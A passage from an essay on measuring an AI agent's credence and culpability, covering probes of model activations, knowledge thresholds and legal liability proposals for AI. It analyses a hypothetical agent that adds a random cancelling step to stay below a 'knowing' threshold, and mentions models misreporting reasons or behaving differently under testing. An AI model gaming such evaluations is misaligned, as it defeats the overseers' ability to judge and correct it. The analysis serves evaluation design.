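Training a model to be coherent can also make it overconfident. Dragonevskiy penalised models for stating probabilities that a simulated trader could exploit. This cut the profit the trader could make by betting on a claim and its negation by a factor of about 100, but half the runs ended with uninformative probabilities until the training also rewarded calibration. At 7 billion parameters, models with almost no measured incoherence were almost maximally confident in most of their answers. A model that gives every claim a probability of 0 or 1 is easy to make coherent, but with a threshold of 0.99 for knowledge, it would count as knowing about every harm it thought likely.

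Training a model to make its choices agree with its stated probabilities weakens one of the evaluator's checks. Without this training, agreement is some evidence that the choice and the probability reflect the same belief, but a trained model may simply calculate its choice from whatever number it has stated. The evaluator would learn more from a trained model by asking for the number and the choice in separate conversations.

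### Looking for the belief inside the model

Researchers can also look for a belief in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *linear probe* is a simple program that learns to classify those activations using a weighted sum. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information it was trained to find, in an easily extracted form.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used probes on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. Given one altered and one unaltered problem, a probe trained to distinguish them ranked the altered one as more suspicious over 98 per cent of the time. It also worked on kinds of error it had not seen in training, so it was not just recognising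 particular mistakes.

The models' stated confidence was much less useful. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models gave one of two extreme values and were wrong about equally often at both. The probe's score was also close to useless for predicting which of the altered problems the model would get wrong. The researchers interpret this as knowing without saying, because the model has registered the error but neither reports it nor acts on it.

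"Knowing" is too strong a word for this result. Goel and colleagues trained the probe with labels showing which problems they had altered, so the probe could use any trace of the alteration, whether or not the model did. If such a trace counted as knowledge, a person would "know" about a pedestrian they hadn't noticed, as long as the pedestrian's image had reached their retina. If only a probe could recover the clean-up agent's information about the files, the agent would count as aware of them only in the broadest sense.

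The model may still have used the information, even though the probe's scores didn't predict its wrong answers. The probe gave almost every altered problem a high score, so the scores could do little to distinguish the problems the model would get right from those it would get wrong.

A better test is to change the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose an investigator finds a pattern that seems to represent "the job will delete the files". Strengthening it should make the agent more willing to pay a technician to restore them, and weakening it should make the agent less willing. If neither has any effect, the pattern carries information that the agent doesn't use in that decision. A positive result would still need checking, because strengthening the pattern might also make the agent more cautious in general.

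A probe's score shows how strongly the probe classifies a case, using a rule it learned from labelled examples, and is not the agent's credence. A probe might give deletion a score of 0.997 when the agent's credence is only 0.7, because the probe combines clues that the agent never put together. To measure the agent's credence, an investigator could instead train the probe to predict the agent's choices at different odds and then check it on new choices. The probe would then measure what guides the agent's behaviour rather than what is true about the files.

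Probes may still reveal something that a model doesn't say. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared beliefs read from inside models with beliefs the models stated during games. In early rounds, the internal beliefs were updated much more closely in line with Bayes' rule than the stated ones. As the games went on, the models' updating became less Bayesian. A probe that works at the start of a long task therefore needs testing again later.

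### A model at 0.93 and a model at 0.997

Suppose an evaluator is testing two capable clean-up agents, one that states a credence of 0.93 that its job will delete the colleague's files and one that states 0.997. The evaluator has restored each agent to its state just before it acted, kept its reasoning, repeated the question in several wordings, and offered choices with thresholds up to 0.95. Each agent's answers and choices fit its stated credence. The table shows what this evidence would support, assuming neither agent is deliberately hiding what it believes.

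| Claim about the agent | Agent stating 0.93 | Agent stating 0.997 |
|---|---|---|
| It thought deletion more likely than not | well supported | well supported |
| It was more than 95 per cent sure | evidence against | supported |
| It was more than 99 per cent sure | evidence against | not established |

The evaluator can say with some confidence that both agents recognised a substantial risk, which is the awareness that recklessness requires. The evaluator can also reasonably conclude that the agent stating 0.997 was surer than the agent stating 0.93. The surer agent would meet a knowledge threshold of either 0.90 or 0.95, while the other would meet only the 0.90 threshold.

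If the threshold is 0.99, the evaluator's only evidence that the second agent was sure enough is the agent's own report. Its choices so far fit a credence of 0.96 as well as one of 0.997. Extending Smolin and Wilder's formula to higher credences would require assuming that a model responds to a change in odds from 99:1 to 330:1 as it does to changes at smaller odds, which nobody has tested. The agent might also round any high probability up to the same familiar number.

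An evaluator could fill much of this gap by testing the agent on side effects of its own actions, using choices whose thresholds are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995. The agent would first have to show that it follows such thresholds when it knows the exact chance of deletion. If it treats known chances of 0.96 and 0.997 alike, the evaluator can't tell from its choices which side of 0.99 its credence is on, even by repeating the test many times.

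## Alternatives to a single threshold

Suppose the knowledge threshold is 0.99, and two clean-up agents delete the same kind of files for the same reason. The first had a credence of 0.989 that it would delete them, and the second had a credence of 0.991, so only the second counts as knowing that it would. Yet over 1,000 such jobs, the first would expect to delete files 989 times and the second 991 times. That difference seems too small to put them in separate categories of blame, and moving the threshold would create the same problem for another pair of agents.

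The difference is also too small to measure. Language models' stated probabilities have varied by about 0.1 when researchers repeated a question, which is 50 times the gap between these agents.

A sharp threshold also gives an agent a reason to stay just below it. Ashton suggests that algorithms might exploit misjudged likelihoods to avoid counting as intending a crime, but an agent can stay below the threshold without misjudging anything. Suppose an agent is certain that its job will delete a colleague's files. It gains 10 points by running the job, and the company deducts 5 points for *knowingly* deleting files. The agent adds a random step that cancels the job 2 per cent of the time. This reduces its credence in deletion to 0.98 and lowers its average gain from the job by only 0.2 points. The agent would pass a calibration check, because it does delete the files 98 per cent of the time.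 The success-conditional probability would reveal the trick, because deletion is certain if the job runs.

Many useful legal rules have arbitrary boundaries. A driver just over the speed limit is barely more dangerous than one just under it, yet few people would abolish speed limits for that reason. But slightly exceeding a speed limit usually brings a small fine, whereas the difference between reckless and knowing homicide can add ten years or more to a sentence. The objection that a threshold is arbitrary is strongest where a tiny difference in credence can change the punishment this much.

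### Weighing risks against reasons

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan would remove the threshold. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), with contributions from Stephen Morse, they replace purpose, knowledge and recklessness with a single standard, under which people are culpable when they choose to impose a risk on others for reasons that don't justify it. According to Holly Lawford-Smith's review of the book, a court would take the risk and the reasons as the agent saw them, but would decide for itself whether those reasons justified the risk.

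Knowledge is then the top of a scale of consciously imposed risk, where the agent thinks the harm is almost certain. Purpose is an extreme on the other scale, because wanting someone dead is one of the worst reasons for endangering them. In *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), Alexander and Ferzan also argue that whether a risk is substantial is not a separate question from whether it is justified, so even a tiny risk can be culpable. One critic gives the example of a man who strolls through a crowd only because he hopes somebody will bump into him and get hurt.

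People who keep the traditional categories agree that, other things being equal, greater certainty makes an agent more culpable. Simons (2022) compares a courier who is almost certain that a package contains drugs with one who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. The more certain courier is more culpable for being willing to act despite the higher risk. The disagreement is about cases where the agents' reasons for acting differ.

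Suppose the loss of a colleague's only copy of some research data counts as 100 points. One agent runs a job that it thinks 60 per cent likely to destroy the data, because the job will remove an untidy icon, which is worth 1 point. Another agent runs a job that it thinks 99 per cent likely to destroy similar data, because the job is certain to rescue a different colleague's work, which is worth 90 points. A simple measure of how far each decision falls short of being justified is

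Cr(harm) × size of harm − Cr(benefit) × size of benefit

This gives (0.6 × 100) − 1 = 59 points for the agent that removes the icon, and (0.99 × 100) − 90 = 9 points for the agent that rescues the work. The agent that removes the icon looks much worse, but with a threshold of 0.99, only the agent that rescues the work counts as having knowingly destroyed the data.

Defenders of the categories can reply that the law considers good reasons separately, as a justification. If the rescued work had been worth 9,000 points, the agent could have argued that it chose the lesser evil. At 90 points that defence fails, and the agent is judged more severely under the categories than the one that risked the data to remove an icon. A judge might correct this when passing sentence, but the two agents would still be in the wrong order under the categories.

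Other writers also doubt the traditional ranking. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing* questions the assumption that intentional harm should bring greater liability than foreseeably risking the same harm. Antill, in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, compares the Code with the view, common among philosophers, that culpability depends on how well a person's reasoning responds to reasons.

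Graded culpability tolerates measurement error better than a threshold does. If an evaluator mistakes a credence of 0.97 for one of 0.99, the expected loss of the research data changes only from 97 points to 99. But the evaluator must also find out why the agent acted, which may be harder than estimating its credence. Lawford-Smith calls the system "utterly impractical" for courts, because they have no brain scanner and defendants have a strong incentive to persuade themselves that their risks were low and their reasons good. Questioning a saved copy of an AI agent is a little closer to a scan, but the copy may still misreport its reasons, and a developer could train the agent to have convenient beliefs.

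### The case for keeping the categories

Graded culpability makes it harder for people to tell in advance which offence they would be committing, and for courts to treat similar cases alike. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010), complains that under Alexander and Ferzan's sample jury instruction, jurors must weigh reasons against risks without being told which reasons count. Two juries could hear the same evidence about the research data and disagree about whether rescuing someone else's work was nearly a good enough reason to take the risk.

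Alexander and Ferzan propose several remedies, including fixed weights for different interests, a sentencing matrix, and sorting reasons into types such as evil, trivial and decent. Simons expects these rules to develop into something like the existing criminal codes. That seems likely, because rules detailed enough to make juries consistent would need their own dividing lines.

Simons also argues that knowingly causing harm differs from risking it in kind as well as degree. In an example from the legal scholar Leo Katz, a driver is speeding to hospital. Knowingly killing one pedestrian to save five passengers seems worse than taking a 20 per cent risk of killing one pedestrian to save one passenger, although the expected benefit is five times the expected harm in both cases. A driver who is certain of the death has decided that the pedestrian will die for the passengers' sake, while one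 who takes the risk can hope that nobody will die.

This is good evidence against simply multiplying harm by probability, but weaker evidence for a separate category, because a graded scale could rise steeply as the probability approached 1. The example also compares certainty with a 20 per cent risk, so it doesn't show whether a credence of 0.98 belongs with certainty or with risk.

The categories also affect which justifications are available. Many kinds of good reason can keep risk-taking from being reckless. But Simons points out that under the *Model Penal Code*, someone who knowingly causes serious harm can justify it only in narrow circumstances, mainly self-defence or choosing the lesser evil. A finding of knowledge therefore creates a strong presumption that the act was wrong. Juries would find that presumption hard to maintain if they weighed every case afresh.

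An agent with a credence of 0.989, just below the threshold, is still reckless if the risk it took was unjustified. Ashton notes that someone who acts with a higher form of intent also acts recklessly, so a prosecutor who can't prove knowledge can often argue recklessness instead. The exact threshold matters most for offences that require knowledge and have no reckless version.

### Whose state of mind matters

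Proposals for AI differ over who would be liable. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider punishing the system itself. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin each week at an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program in 2015. Its makers were easy to identify, but a program might one day commit a crime in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Abbott and Sarch call cases with no identifiable guilty person "Hard AI Crimes".

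One proposal is that an AI knows a fact if it has enough of the dispositions of an agent that is practically certain of it. For example, it might say yes when asked whether the fact is practically certain, act as if it were, and revise its plans on learning that it isn't. Under this proposal, an AI would be reckless if it recognised a substantial probability short of practical certainty.

An agent that doesn't care about a side effect may have no plans that depend on the harm, so the most useful of these signs is its answer when asked whether the harm is practically certain. But two agents with a credence of 0.95 could answer differently because one uses "practically certain" more loosely. An evaluator could ask for a number instead, but would again need a threshold.

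Abbott and Sarch reject punishing AI because it would have significant drawbacks and require radical legal changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. Their account of knowledge can still help an evaluator understand a system without punishing it.

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) is about the liability of an AI's creators and users. Suppose a bank tells a trading program to maximise profit, and the program learns to manipulate the market. If nobody can tell how the program makes decisions, its behaviour is little evidence of what the bank intended or foresaw. In an American case about "spoofing" (placing orders and cancelling them once the price has moved), the programmer testified that the trader had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy". There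 would be no such testimony if a program had discovered the tactic by itself.

Bathaee would make liability depend on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it. Ordinary tests of intent would apply to someone who supervises a transparent system. Someone who lets an opaque system run unsupervised could be liable for harm they neither intended nor foresaw. Between these extremes, courts would mostly ask whether the person had been negligent.

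The argument about opacity is weaker for today's language models than it was for the systems of 2018. Smolin and Wilder could predict the best models' decisions fairly well from their stated probabilities, without following the computations inside them. But this is evidence only about the model's state of mind. A credence of 0.997 in the clean-up agent doesn't show that its developer expected the files to disappear, so Bathaee's point about human intent still holds.

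In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, instead of looking for a mental state in the programs. Where an offence or civil claim would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and deploy the AI would have to show reasonable care.

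For example, suppose someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes and it invents some. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a reckless journalist. Its designers should have tested it, filtered harmful output and updated it as problems emerged. Anyone who publishes the list still has a state of mind, so the ordinary rules of defamation would largely apply to them.

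Their main argument is that the law requires a guilty mind partly to protect human freedom. If people were liable for every unreasonable statement, they might keep quiet when they had something valuable to say, but a program has no such freedom to protect. However, the liability falls on people, who do have that freedom, and this weakens the argument. The argument works best for compensation, where negligence is already a familiar standard, and less well for serious crimes.

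English law once applied a similar presumption to people. In the early 1960s, the House of Lords held in *DPP v Smith* that a person intended a foreseeable result if it was the natural consequence of the act. Ashton reports that the law soon abandoned this position because it blurred the boundary between murder and manslaughter.

Under an objective standard, the difference between 0.93 and 0.997 would matter much less. A court would ask whether the company should have made the clean-up agent list the folder or back it up first. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, similarly proposes training and testing models for reasonable behaviour, and cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for false information from its chatbot. The tribunal didn't have to decide what the chatbot believed. But a developer still needs to know whether an agent deleted files by mistake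 or knowingly, because retraining it to predict deletions better would help only if it made a mistake.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves like an intentional agent. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a score from 0 to 4 for each of five traits: purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions without a prompt), persistence over time, and coherence. The average places the system in one of five levels. Higher levels call for closer supervision or tighter limits, but liability stays with humans. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet validated the test, and warn that systems might behave differently during testing.

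These scores describe a system in general, so they can't establish whether it knew about a particular side effect. The average can also hide foresight, the most relevant trait. A system with no foresight and full marks for every other trait would score 3.2 (level 3), while one with full marks for foresight and 1 for every other trait would score 1.6 (level 1). Chiappetta and Mahari mention limiting a system's planning to reduce its foresight, but a system that foresees less may cause just as much harm without knowing it.

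### A band of credences

A middle course would keep the category of knowledge but replace the single threshold with a band. An agent would count as knowing that a harm would occur if its credence were above 0.99, and as not knowing if its credence were below 0.95. Between these figures, an evaluator would need further evidence that the agent regarded the harm as practically certain. The figures here are illustrative, and a legislature or evaluator would have to choose the actual ones.

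If an agent has a credence of 0.97, the further evidence could be that it took the folder off tomorrow's backup list because the files would be gone, or that it added a random step to get below the threshold. The seriousness of the harm and the weakness of the agent's reasons should not count as evidence, because they don't show what it expected.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also uses several kinds of evidence, proposing a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the conduct could then be attributed to developers, deployers, integrators or users. A band, by contrast, uses further evidence only when the credence is close to the boundary.

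Each approach would require an evaluator of the clean-up agent to establish different things.

| Approach | What the evaluator has to establish |
|---|---|
| Single threshold of 0.99 | Which side of 0.99 the agent's credence was on |
| Graded culpability | Its approximate credence, its reasons, and how much each reason should count |
| Abbott and Sarch | Whether it would call the deletion practically certain, and whether it would plan and act accordingly |
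| Bathaee | How transparent the agent was and how closely anyone supervised it |
| Ayres and Balkin | Which harms people could foresee and which precautions were reasonable |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | How the agent scores on five traits across a range of tasks |
| Band from 0.95 to 0.99 | Whether its credence was below, inside or above the band, and any further evidence of what it expected |

The band makes better use of the evidence evaluators can currently obtain. An agent might state a credence of 0.997 while its choices show only that its credence was above 0.95. Under a single threshold of 0.99, it would count as knowing based only on its stated credence. Its choices are enough, however, to place it either inside the band or above it. If it also took the folder off the backup list because the files would be gone, it counts as knowing in either case, so the evaluator doesn't have to distinguish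 0.96 from 0.997.

A band still has a sharp cutoff at each edge. Without further evidence, the agent at 0.991 counts as knowing and the agent at 0.989 doesn't, just as before. If both took the folder off the backup list, both count as knowing, but the same evidence would not be enough for an agent at 0.949. The band therefore helps only when an agent leaves other signs of what it expected, and a developer could train an agent to leave fewer. Evaluators would also need to publish in advance what qualifies as further evidence, or the band would lose much of the predictability that makes a fixed threshold attractive.
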